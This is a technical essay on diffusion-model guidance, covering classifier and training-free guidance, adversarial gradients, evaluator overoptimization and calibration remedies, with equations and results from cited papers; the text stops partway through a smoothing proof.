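# What diffusion guidance reveals about optimizing against learned evaluators

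## Diffusion models, guidance and learned evaluators

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images, sound or other data by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. On its own it produces samples that resemble its training data, but users usually want something narrower, such as a dog of one breed, a picture that fits a caption, or a picture that people will like. Guidance methods steer the steps toward such a goal. Many rely on an evaluator, a trained network whose output steers or judges the samples. The evaluator can be a classifier that gives the probability of a label, a reward model that predicts human preferences, or CLIP, a network from OpenAI that measures how well an image matches a text. The guidance scale $w$ sets how strongly the evaluator's output alters each step.

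Every evaluator is a network trained on examples, and it makes mistakes. When does pushing a generator toward images that the evaluator rates highly improve the images, rather than only raise the rating?

Pushing images toward a class chosen from a classifier's list has produced both better images and unrecognizable ones. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, steered a diffusion model with a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. At a guidance scale of 1, the classifier gave the samples a probability of around 50% for the requested class, but they did not look like that class. Raising the scale increased the probability to nearly 100%, and at a scale of 10 the samples requested as corgis looked far more like corgis. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*,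 also pushed images toward the classes of an ImageNet classifier, but without a generator. Their images reached a probability of 99.99% and were mostly unrecognizable.

### From noise to image and back

The forward process of a diffusion model turns a training image into noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, divided it into 1,000 steps, each of which shrinks the image slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise. A sum of Gaussian noises is itself Gaussian, so one formula gives the result after any number of steps $t$:

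$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean image, $\varepsilon$ is an array of random Gaussian numbers, one for each pixel value, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ grows. In Ho and colleagues' schedule, the factor multiplying $x_0$ is about 0.006 at the last step, so the result is practically pure noise.

The denoiser is the network that learns to undo this. It takes a noisy image and the step number, and estimates the noise. Training repeats one exercise: draw an image, a step and some noise, mix them by the formula above, and adjust the network $\varepsilon_\theta$ to reduce the squared error

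$$\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \rVert^2$$

Subtracting the estimated noise gives an estimate of the clean image. Many different clean images could have produced the same noisy one, and their average minimizes the squared error. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that the best possible denoiser therefore outputs the expected clean image. That average is a blur when the noise is heavy and sharpens as the noise falls. Early sampling steps settle the overall layout of a picture, and later ones fill in detail.

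The estimated noise also carries information about probability. Write $p_t$ for the probability density of noisy images at step $t$. The score is the gradient of the logarithm of that density, and the denoiser supplies it up to a known factor:

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(x_t) \approx -\frac{\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The score points in the direction in which a noisy image most quickly becomes more probable. This use of "score" has nothing to do with marks or grades, so "rating" or "reward" is a safer term for the number an evaluator gives an image.

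To generate an image, a sampler starts from pure noise and applies the following update until it reaches $t = 0$:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\Big(x_t + \beta_t\,\nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(x_t)\Big) + \sigma_t z$$

Here $\beta_t$ is the variance of the noise the forward process added at step $t$, $\alpha_t$ is $1-\beta_t$, and $z$ is fresh noise of size $\sigma_t$. *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) breaks the update into a linear term, the score, and noise. Only the score has to be learned. Some samplers leave out the fresh noise. According to *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), samplers with and without it follow very different paths but pass through the same distribution at each noise level.

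Guidance modifies the score. Classifier guidance adds the gradient of a separately trained classifier to the score at every step, while classifier-free guidance gets a similar effect from the diffusion model's own predictions.

### What a classifier's gradient contains

A classifier takes an image $x$ and outputs a probability $p(y \mid x)$ for each label $y$. Training uses derivatives to find how to change the network's weights so that the right label becomes more probable. The same method can find how to change the pixels while the weights stay fixed. This gives the classifier's input gradient, $\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)$. For a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, the gradient consists of 150,528 numbers, each giving the rate at which the label's log probability changes with one pixel value.

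For ordinary classifiers, a step along this gradient toward "corgi" does not make a picture look more like a corgi. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a change people could hardly perceive could make a network misclassify an image. The same change could also make a second network, trained on a different part of the data, misclassify it. Such an altered input is called an adversarial example.

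*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers a simple explanation of why tiny changes to an image can greatly change a classifier's output. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of $n$ pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If every pixel value changes by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative, all the changes increase the sum. It grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With 150,528 pixel values and an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, the sum grows by more than $1{,}000m$. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel.

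Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the trick to work. They tested this by shifting every pixel by a fixed amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, a shift of 0.25 caused one network to misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. Its average confidence on them was 97.6%.

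A network can have this weakness without peculiar training data, or any training at all. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied convolutional networks, a standard design for images, with random weights. They proved that a single gradient step flips the network's answer with probability at least 0.95. For typical images, the step's length is on the order of the image's own length divided by the square root of the number of input values. With 150,528 input values, that is a few thousandths of the image's length, up to a constant factor. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions, and it doesn't cover trained networks. Still, it suggests that the weakness comes largely from having very many input values.

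Repeating the step is gradient ascent, which Nguyen and colleagues used in the experiment mentioned above. They began with the average ImageNet picture plus a trace of noise and climbed until the classifier's probability for the chosen class reached 99.99%. Penalizing large pixel values made the results more recognizable but slightly lowered confidence. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) reports that 100 steps from random noise likewise gave unrecognizable images, which later classifiers of small photographs classified with about 100% confidence. Starting from a real photograph does not help much either. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, observed that following an ordinary classifier's gradient gradually turns the photograph grainy, whereas robust classifiers, which are trained to keep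 their answer under small worst-case changes to the image, yield visible features of the target class.

Goodfellow's arithmetic explains part of why the changes look like grain. The quickest way to raise the probability is to make many small pixel changes at once, and nothing requires neighboring pixels to form a shape. Nguyen and colleagues added a second reason. A classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, and real photographs fill only a small part of each region. The probability can still be close to 1 far from any photograph, because the classifier was never trained on images like these. An image also doesn't need everything that belongs to a class. When Nguyen and colleagues searched by simulated evolution instead of gradients, their "starfish" image had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish but didn't show a starfish. An adversarial gradient is a direction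 that raises an evaluator's rating without adding what the rating is meant to measure.

Larger networks have not removed the problem. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) optimized pixels against CLIP and got images that looked like meaningless noise but that CLIP rated a near-perfect match to the text. They then built the image as a sum of layers, with resolutions from a single pixel up to full size, and optimized all the layers together, with small random shifts and added noise. With the same kind of evaluator, this method produced recognizable volcanoes and winter streets. So CLIP's gradient does contain usable information about how things look, but whether that information appears in the result depends on which images the optimization can choose from.

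Fort and Whitaker also had to keep the optimization from exploiting the evaluator by spelling out the requested content as lettering in the picture. To do this, they subtracted a multiple of the match to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". Unlike static, lettering appears in plenty of real photographs, so requiring only that images look natural would not prevent it.

### The tilted distribution

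Nguyen and colleagues suggested in 2014 that a model of the whole image distribution would be harder to fool, because it could discount images that are improbable in themselves. They could not test the idea, since the generative models of the time did not scale to ImageNet. Diffusion models do, and guidance puts the two parts together. Let $p(x)$ be the generator's probability for an image and $e(x)$ the probability that the evaluator gives to the wanted label. The tilted distribution is

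$$p_w(x) \propto p(x)\, e(x)^w$$

The formula multiplies each image's probability under the generator by the evaluator's probability raised to the power $w$, then rescales so that the total is 1. For a reward model with reward $r(x)$, the factor becomes $\exp(w\,r(x))$, which is identical when the reward is the log of the evaluator's probability.

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, write the guidance formula for a class-conditional generator, so $w = 0$ gives ordinary conditional sampling. An unconditional generator needs a scale of $w + 1$ to reach the same distribution in theory, because one factor of the classifier's probability is needed to make it conditional.

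To see what the exponent does, suppose that a generator can produce only three images and the wanted label is "corgi". It produces a vague dog with probability 0.90, a passable corgi with probability 0.09, and a patch of fur texture with probability 0.01. The evaluator rates the vague dog 0.2, the passable corgi 0.6, and the texture 0.99. Suppose also that the first two ratings equal the fraction of people who would call the image a corgi, but that nobody would call the texture one, so its rating is an error.

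At $w = 1$ the products are 0.18, 0.054 and 0.0099. They add up to 0.2439, and dividing each product by that sum gives the new probabilities. The other rows of the table follow the same way.

| Guidance scale | Vague dog | Passable corgi | Fur texture | Evaluator's average rating | Average recognition by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w = 0$ | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| $w = 1$ | 73.8% | 22.1% | 4.1% | 0.32 | 0.28 |
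| $w = 3$ | 19.8% | 53.5% | 26.7% | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| $w = 10$ | 0.001% | 5.7% | 94.3% | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The evaluator's average rating keeps rising as $w$ increases. Recognition by people also rises at first, but then collapses. The initial rise occurs because most of the probability that leaves the vague dog goes to the passable corgi. This pattern is called overoptimization, where further optimization raises the rating while real quality stalls or falls. The exploit's probability is already growing at $w = 1$, but the gain from the passable corgi hides its effect.

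The generator's probability enters the product once, and the evaluator's error enters it $w$ times. Each extra unit of $w$ multiplies the odds of the texture against the passable corgi by 0.99/0.6, or 1.65. Those odds are 1 to 9 under the generator alone, so the texture overtakes the corgi when $w$ reaches about 4.4. If the generator had given the texture a probability of $10^{-30}$, as it might for television static, the texture would not overtake the corgi until $w$ reached about 133. A good generator therefore protects strongly against noise-like exploits but much less against plausible ones such as lettering. This analysis assumes exact tilting, which practical samplers only approximate.

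### Automatic measures

Researchers rarely have people look at every sample, so they report most results on guidance as automatic measures. Dhariwal and Nichol describe four of the usual ones. Inception Score is high when an image classifier called Inception assigns each image confidently to one class and the images together cover many classes. Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares generated images with real ones. It summarizes the internal features that Inception computes for each set by their mean and covariance, then measures the distance between the two summaries. Lower FID is better, and both poor images and missing variety raise it.

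Precision and recall measure those two faults separately. Precision measures fidelity as the fraction of generated images that fall within the region occupied by real ones. Recall measures diversity as the fraction of real images that fall within the region occupied by generated ones. A generator that produces one perfect corgi over and over has high precision and very low recall. For images made from text, CLIP score measures how closely the image matches the caption, using the cosine similarity between the vectors that CLIP computes for the two.

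CLIP score is the direct output of a trained network, and Inception Score is a simple function of such a network's output. FID, precision and recall are statistics computed from a trained network's features, so they miss differences that those features don't capture. Dhariwal and Nichol call such measures useful but imperfect proxies for human judgment.

The difficulty is greater for guidance. Ho and Salimans pointed out that steering along a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack on an image classifier, and asked whether guidance improves FID and Inception Score simply because it is adversarial to such classifiers. They noted that Inception Score is designed to reward images that a classifier can label confidently.

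### The independent judge

Only an independent judge, one that the optimization did not target, can settle the question. This can be a group of people, or an evaluator that took no part in the steering and shares as little as possible with the one that did. Guidance has worked if the rating rises and the independent judge agrees that the output is better. Without that agreement, a higher rating is not evidence of improvement.

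Two networks can be more or less independent of each other, and Nguyen and colleagues measured how this affects whether the same images fool both. They took images evolved to fool one ImageNet network and showed them to a second network with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. The second network assigned the same wrong label to 64.4% of the images, although both networks were more than 99% confident for only 6.1%. When the networks had different designs but the same training data, they agreed on the label for only around 20% of the images. Checking with a second network therefore exposes many exploits, and it exposes more when that network differs more from the evaluator.

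A separate evaluator is no longer useful as a check once the images are optimized against it too. Nguyen and colleagues also evolved images against the average rating of three networks with different designs, and the images still reached a confidence of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

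## Classifier guidance and the evaluator's gradient

In 2021 the leading image generators were generative adversarial networks, or GANs. GAN users could give up variety in exchange for more convincing images by drawing the network's random input from a narrower range. Diffusion models lacked such a control, so Dhariwal and Nichol used a classifier's gradient to provide one. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, and later Yang Song and colleagues, had already shown that such gradients can steer a diffusion model. Dhariwal and Nichol applied the idea to large ImageNet models in 2021 and measured the effect of changing the guidance scale.

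### The guided step

An unguided sampler draws each slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian distribution. The diffusion model computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of that distribution from the current image $x_t$. To get images with a label $y$, Bayes' rule multiplies the distribution by the probability of the label:

$$p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, y) \propto p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\; p(y\mid x_{t-1})$$

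The last factor does not depend on $x_t$, because $x_t$ is $x_{t-1}$ with added noise that carries no information about the label. A classifier supplies this factor. It has to work on partly denoised images, so Dhariwal and Nichol trained theirs on noisy ones.

Nobody can sample from this product exactly, since the classifier is a large network and not a simple formula. Dhariwal and Nichol therefore approximate its log probability by a straight line around $\mu$. Let $g$ be the gradient of $\log p(y\mid x)$ at $x=\mu$. With a guidance scale of $w$, the logarithm of the product is then, up to a constant,

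$$-\tfrac12 (x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu) + w\,(x-\mu)^\top g$$

Completing the square gives

$$-\tfrac12 (x-\mu-w\Sigma g)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu-w\Sigma g) + \text{constant}$$

This is the log density of a Gaussian with mean $\mu + w\Sigma g$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$, so guidance shifts the center of the step without changing its randomness.

The straight line is a good approximation if the classifier's log probability has low curvature compared with $\Sigma^{-1}$, which means that its gradient hardly changes over the region where the step is likely to land. Dhariwal and Nichol consider this assumption reasonable when there are very many steps, because the variance of each step then shrinks toward zero. A larger scale $w$ makes the assumption harder to satisfy because it multiplies the curvature as well as the slope.

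The full algorithm is short:

1. Start from an image $x_T$ of pure noise.
2. Run the diffusion model on $x_t$ to get $\mu$ and $\Sigma$.
3. Run the classifier on $x_t$ and compute the gradient of $\log p(y\mid x_t)$ with respect to the pixels.
4. Draw $x_{t-1}$ from the Gaussian with mean $\mu + w\Sigma g$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and repeat from step 2 until $t=0$.

The algorithm takes the gradient at $x_t$, whereas the derivation takes it at $\mu$. The two points are close together when the steps are short.

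This recipe fails for deterministic samplers such as DDIM, which add no fresh noise. Their $\Sigma$ is zero, so the shift $w\Sigma g$ would be zero as well. For these samplers, Dhariwal and Nichol change the noise estimate instead. The estimated noise is the score multiplied by $-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, so adding the classifier's gradient to the score gives

$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - w\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t)$$

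The sampler then continues as usual with $\hat\varepsilon$ in place of $\varepsilon_\theta$. It removes this noise from $x_t$ to get an estimate $\hat x_0$ of the clean image, then mixes $\hat x_0$ and $\hat\varepsilon$ at the next, lower noise level:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat\varepsilon$$

### Results on ImageNet

At 256 by 256 pixels, the classifier had 54 million parameters and the diffusion model 554 million. Dhariwal and Nichol guided both an unconditional diffusion model and a conditional one, which already receives the class label as input. The table gives the results. sFID is a variant of FID that is more sensitive to the spatial arrangement of a picture, and lower values are better for both.

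| Diffusion model | Scale | FID | sFID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | none | 26.21 | 6.35 | 39.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Unconditional | 1 | 33.03 | 6.99 | 32.92 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Unconditional | 10 | 12.00 | 10.40 | 95.41 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Conditional | none | 10.94 | 6.02 | 100.98 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | 1 | 4.59 | 5.25 | 186.70 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
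| Conditional | 10 | 9.11 | 10.93 | 283.92 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

For the conditional model, guidance at scale 1 cut FID by more than half, to 4.59, compared with 6.95 for BigGAN-deep, the best GAN in the comparison. At scale 10, Inception Score and precision rose further, but recall dropped to about half its unguided value and FID doubled. Lost variety alone may explain the higher FID, since precision was still rising. sFID also doubled, to 10.93, which is more worrying, although lost variety can raise that measure too.

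The best scale also depends on the image resolution and the sampler, so no scale is strong or weak in itself. After trying several values, Dhariwal and Nichol chose 0.5 for conditional models at 128 pixels, 1 at 256 and 4 at 512. With a deterministic sampler and only 25 steps, they chose scales more than twice as large.

The classifier's gradient contributes something that the diffusion model's own density does not. Dhariwal and Nichol tested whether the gain could come simply from favoring images to which the diffusion model already assigns high probability. Using their 128-pixel model without a classifier, they either shrank the random noise added at each step or scaled up the model's noise estimate. Both changes made the images smooth and blurry, and at low settings both precision and recall were low.

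### The anomaly at scale 1

At scale 1, the guided unconditional model had worse FID, Inception Score and precision than the same model without guidance. At that scale, the classifier gave the requested class a probability of around 50%, although the pictures did not show that class.

In theory, scale 1 should have been exactly right. By Bayes' rule,

$$\nabla_x\log p_t(x) + \nabla_x\log p_t(y\mid x) = \nabla_x\log p_t(x\mid y)$$

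at every noise level. With perfect networks and very short steps, an unconditional model guided at scale 1 would produce the same images as a conditional model without guidance. The measured FIDs were 33.03 and 10.94, and the Inception Scores 32.92 and 100.98. Some of that gap may come from the diffusion models themselves, which Dhariwal and Nichol trained separately. But the unconditional model got much closer to the conditional one once the classifier's gradient was ten times as large, which makes the gradient the main suspect.

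Weak guidance failed here, and guidance ten times as strong produced the corgi. At least over this range, the classifier's rating became a better guide to what the picture showed as the optimization got stronger. This anomaly counts against the simple rule that weak optimization against a learned evaluator brings real improvement and stronger optimization brings exploitation.

Scale 1 may have failed because the denoiser filters the gradient. Pixel changes that look like noise disappear in later steps, whereas a slight push toward the outline of a dog can survive and grow into a dog. A larger scale could then make that push strong enough to decide what the picture shows. Dhariwal and Nichol did not test this or any other explanation. They justified the larger scale by noting that it raises the classifier's probability to the power $w$, as in the tilted distribution. That describes the distribution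 the larger scale is meant to sample from, but it doesn't explain why scale 1 failed.

### Good probabilities with bad gradients

A classifier can be nearly right about every probability and still have a useless gradient. Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, proved this with a simple construction. Take the true probability of a label and multiply it, over part of the input space, by

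$$1+\delta\sin(n x_1)$$

where $x_1$ is one of the input values. The ripple changes the probability by a fraction of at most $\delta$, but it changes the slope by about $n\delta$. If $\delta = 1/\sqrt n$, the error in the probability vanishes as $n$ grows while the error in the gradient grows without limit.

In a simulation with 50 input values, Sahu and colleagues raised $n$ from 10 to 1,000. The average divergence between the classifier's probabilities and the true ones fell from about 0.02 to 0.002, but the mean squared error of the gradient rose from about 4 to about 300. Ordinary training would not reveal the problem, because the usual loss, cross-entropy, equals this divergence plus a constant and so measures only the probabilities. Rapid ripples also violate the low-curvature assumption behind the guided step.

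The same paper gives conditions under which accurate probabilities do guarantee an accurate gradient. The added noise makes the true label probabilities smooth. Suppose the classifier is equally smooth. If the average divergence is $\varepsilon^2$, the mean squared error of the gradient is then at most about $d\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of input values, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Halving this bound requires a divergence four times smaller, and Sahu and colleagues proved that the dependence on $\varepsilon$ cannot be improved.

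The guarantee is weak for large image models. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that typical deep classifiers may not meet some of the smoothness conditions. Their bound on the error of the final samples also contains the factor $1/p(y)^w$, where $p(y)$ is the label's frequency. For one of 1,000 equally common classes, that factor is $10^{30}$ at guidance scale $w = 10$.

A more realistic test used handwritten digits. Two classifiers had the same architecture except for their activation functions, which were smooth in one and had sharp corners in the other. Their accuracies were 86.7% and 86.1%, and their losses were almost identical, but the smooth one had smaller gradients with less curvature. When each classifier guided a diffusion model, a third classifier, trained separately on clean digits, recognized the requested digit more often in the samples guided by the smooth one. This supports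 the theory, though only on small, simple images. Test accuracy is thus a poor way to choose an evaluator for guidance.

### Overconfidence and vanishing gradients

A gradient can also point in a useful direction but be too small. With only two labels, the gradient of the log probability is

$$\nabla_x\log p = (1-p)\,\nabla_x\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The factor $1-p$ shrinks the gradient as the classifier becomes confident. The factor is 0.5 at a probability of 50% and 0.01 at 99%. A larger scale compensates. If the gradient of the log odds stays the same, a classifier at 95% and scale 10 pushes as hard as one at 50% and scale 1. This fits the higher final probabilities that Dhariwal and Nichol saw at scale 10, but it doesn't explain why the pictures at 50% lacked the class.

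A vanishing classifier gradient is harmless if the picture is finished, but if the classifier becomes confident too early, the remaining steps run almost without guidance. *Entropy-driven Sampling and Training Scheme for Conditional Diffusion Generation* (2022), by Guangcong Zheng and colleagues, reports that the classifier's prediction comes close to 100% for a single class during sampling, after which its gradient no longer supplies detail. Their method enlarges the gradient as the entropy of the prediction falls. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many classes and near zero when it is concentrated on one. Combined with a classifier trained to be less confident, this method improved FID on 128-pixel ImageNet from 2.97 to 2.68, but recall fell from 0.59 to 0.56.

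*Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* (Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic, 2025) reports the same overconfidence in ready-made classifiers. These classifiers cannot handle noisy images, so at each step they classified the diffusion model's current estimate of the clean image. For the most confident quarter of samples, their confidence was almost perfect through most of sampling.

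Javid and colleagues first tried to improve the classifier's calibration. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 80% of the images it labels with 80% confidence really have that label. They fine-tuned a classifier with an extra penalty for the mismatch between confidence and correctness. FID improved from 6.15 to 5.94 on 10,000 samples, while precision rose slightly and recall fell slightly.

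Another remedy changes the guidance objective rather than the classifier. It adds a penalty when the classifier's prediction departs from a target that gives the wanted class a probability of about 10% and divides the rest equally among the other classes. Once the wanted class exceeds that level, the penalty opposes further increases. This objective favors lower classifier confidence than ordinary guidance does, yet the best version improved FID from 2.19 to 2.13 and recall from 0.58 to 0.60.

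The improvement is small, and Javid and colleagues judged it only by FID, precision and recall. Still, raising the classifier's confidence was evidently not necessary to improve the samples. The remedies also carry different risks. When a classifier already gives the label a probability near 1, its gradient vanishes, which limits how far guidance moves the sample. Enlarging the gradient removes that limit whether or not the confidence is justified, while calibration is meant to make the confidence justified.

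### Did guidance produce adversarial examples?

Dhariwal and Nichol wrote that they could raise the scale by an order of magnitude "without obtaining adversarial examples". They supported this with pictures and the automatic measures in the table. They also compared a handful of samples with the most similar training images and found no copies, but that tests for memorization, not adversarial content.

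Their evidence rules out the worst case, since the samples at scale 10 looked nothing like the static that comes from following a classifier's gradient without a generator. The Inception network, which was not used for guidance, also classified them with more confidence. But it was also trained on ImageNet, and Inception Score rewards confidence in any class, not just the requested one. Dhariwal and Nichol did not report how often people, or a second classifier, recognized the requested class.

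Later work did find failures. In *Rethinking Conditional Diffusion Sampling with Progressive Guidance* (2023), Dinh, Liu and Xu showed guided samples that the classifier rated highly although their features looked wrong, such as a leopard without a proper face. They also found that the same pressure reduced variety. Samples of the Brittany spaniel were mostly frontal views of the dog's face, which is easy to classify, and lacked the poses and backgrounds of real photographs.

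They argued that ordinary guidance suppresses whatever the wanted class shares with its relatives, because raising one class's probability lowers all the others. Their method, progressive guidance, replaces the single gradient with a weighted sum over all classes:

$$\sum_i s_i\,\nabla_x\log p(y_i\mid x_t),\qquad \sum_i s_i = 1$$

The starting weights come from CLIP's measure of how similar the classes' written descriptions are. When the target is a leopard, the weights at the first step are 0.0022 for leopard, 0.0016 for tiger and 0.0014 for panther. The leopard weight grows to 0.36 halfway through and 0.99 at the end. The early steps can therefore build a generic big cat, which the later steps turn into a leopard. Keeping the starting weights fixed throughout worsened FID on 64-pixel images from 5.16 to 73.10, compared with 6.40 for ordinary guidance.

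To test for adversarial content, Dinh and colleagues ran the samples through a group of separately trained classifiers and averaged their accuracy. On 256-pixel images, accuracy rose from 79.65% with ordinary guidance to 85.04% with progressive guidance, at nearly the same FID. This is a much better check than the guiding classifier's own score, but part of the gain may come from more typical images, which are easier to classify. Recall fell from 0.52 to 0.49 in their main comparison at this resolution. They also found that progressive guidance does not fix cases where the diffusion model's influence outweighs the classifier's and the image shows no trace of the class. These cases resemble the anomaly at scale 1, except that the classifier's confidence was low.

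In *Compress Guidance in Conditional Diffusion Sampling* (2024), the same three researchers, Dinh, Liu and Xu, then measured directly how much of a rating is specific to the guiding classifier. They used Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier to guide 64-pixel samples, and tested the samples with a copy of that classifier that they had trained for a further 10,000 steps and with ResNet-152, a standard image classifier. The table shows how often each classifier recognized the requested class.

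| Images | Guiding classifier | Retrained copy | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 64.5% | 63.5% | not reported |
| Guidance at all 250 steps | 90.8% | 62.5% | 34.2% |
| Guidance at the first 50 steps only | 63.1% | 55.2% | 33.6% |
| Guidance at 50 steps spread over the process | 91.2% | 64.2% | 34.9% |

Dinh and colleagues took the gap between 90.8% and 62.5% as evidence that the samples fit the guide's particular weights instead of the class. But the copy recognized the guided samples about as often as it recognized real photographs, so by that measure the samples were not defective. The guide's accuracy was 26 points higher on the guided samples than on real photographs, and almost none of that gain carried over to the copy, which started from the same weights. The low figure for ResNet-152 is hard to interpret without that network's accuracy on real photographs of the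 same size.

Most of the guide's surplus accuracy over the other networks came from late guidance. Compared with stopping after the first 50 steps, guiding the other 200 raised the guide's accuracy by about 28 points, the copy's by 7 and ResNet-152's by less than 1. Dinh and colleagues proposed computing the gradient at only 50 of the 250 steps and making each push correspondingly larger. This saved time and improved FID from 6.40 to 5.91, but narrowed the gap between the guide and its copy only from 28 points to 27.

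## Evaluators trained on noisy images and on clean ones

Dhariwal and Nichol trained their classifier on images at every noise level. Applying their method to a new goal requires training another network this way. Public networks can already recognize faces, outline objects or match captions to pictures, but most were trained only on clean images.

Networks trained only on clean images do badly if they receive the noisy image as it is. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) compares classifiers trained with and without noise on two sets of face photographs and a more specialized set. The classifiers trained without noise lost much of their accuracy on noisy images, and their gradients became unstable. In *GradCheck*, Vaeth and colleagues (2024) found that stabilizing such gradients considerably improved the samples. Both papers call noise-trained classifiers "robust",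 although the word usually refers to training against worst-case changes.

### Rating an estimate of the clean image

Training-free guidance avoids the problem by cleaning the image before the evaluator sees it. Each sampling step adds the following operations:

1. Run the denoiser on the noisy image $x_t$ and subtract the estimated noise. Tweedie's formula gives the expected clean image:

$$\hat x_0(x_t)=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

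2. Give $\hat x_0$ to the ordinary evaluator and compute a loss $\ell$, which is low when the evaluator is satisfied. For a classifier, $\ell(x)=-\log p(y\mid x)$.
3. Backpropagate from the loss through the evaluator and then through the denoiser, to find how $\ell$ changes with each value of $x_t$.
4. Move the sample a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

This differs from the exact guidance term. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, write the two side by side. The exact term is

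$$\nabla_{x_t}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\ell(x_0)}\,\big|\,x_t\big]$$

and the shortcut is

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log e^{-\ell(\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t])}=-\nabla_{x_t}\,\ell\big(\hat x_0(x_t)\big)$$

The exact term is the average of the evaluator's probabilities over all the clean images that could have produced $x_t$. A classifier trained on noisy images learns this average directly. The shortcut moves the expectation inside the loss, so it averages the images first and then applies the evaluator to the averaged image.

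Suppose a noisy image is equally likely to have come from a bird facing left or one facing right, and the classifier gives each clean image a probability of 0.9 for "bird". The exact average is 0.9. The shortcut applies the classifier to an overlay of two half-transparent birds, which might score 0.2. The guidance then steers sampling to correct a fault that no finished picture would have. The two terms can differ greatly early in sampling, when the layout is still open, but they agree near the end, once only one clean image remains plausible.

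One proposed repair is to rate several random images scattered around $\hat x_0$ and average the ratings. Shen and colleagues argue that this fails for large images. In many dimensions, nearly all Gaussian samples lie at about the same distance from their center, so the scattered images are all $\hat x_0$ plus noise, and are unlikely to include any of the clean images that could have produced $x_t$.

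Shen and colleagues analyze training-free guidance as optimization. They prove that, under smoothness assumptions, a guided step lowers the loss by at least a fixed fraction. The loss keeps falling as long as the denoising between guided steps doesn't undo the gain, and it is unlikely to do so late in sampling, when each denoising step changes little. The theorem covers only the loss, so it doesn't guarantee that the picture shows what the evaluator was supposed to detect.

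Backpropagating through the denoiser gives some protection. For an ideal denoiser, this step multiplies the evaluator's gradient by the covariance of the clean images that could have produced $x_t$, and by a number that depends on the noise level. This nearly removes the parts of the gradient along directions in which those images hardly vary, such as most kinds of static, but keeps changes along directions in which they do vary, whether or not those changes help.

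Some methods skip backpropagation through the denoiser and correct the clean estimate directly. Lai and colleagues divide training-free methods by whether they correct the clean estimate or the noise estimate. Shen and colleagues found a drawback of correcting the clean estimate when they guided a model of human movement toward a target position in the last frame. Without backpropagation through the denoiser, the gradient changed only the last frame, so the earlier frames were not guided toward the target. The loss was a simple distance formula, which shows that this kind of shortcut can occur even without a learned evaluator.

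### What averaging over noise removes

Why should training on noisy images give better gradients? Shen and colleagues base their answer on a smoothing result. Take any loss $\ell$ whose size never exceeds $C$, however jagged it is, and average it over Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$:

$$\hat\ell(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[\ell(x+\sigma\varepsilon)\big]$$

The averaged loss is Lipschitz with constant

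$$\frac{C}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}$$

which means that moving $x$ by a distance $d$ changes $\hat\ell$ by at most $d$ times this constant. The proof is short. The slope of $\hat\ell$ in any direction equals the average of $\ell(x+\sigma\varepsilon)$ times the component of $\varepsilon$ in that direction, divided by $\sigma$. The loss is at most $C$ in size, and the average size of a standard Gaussian number is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8.

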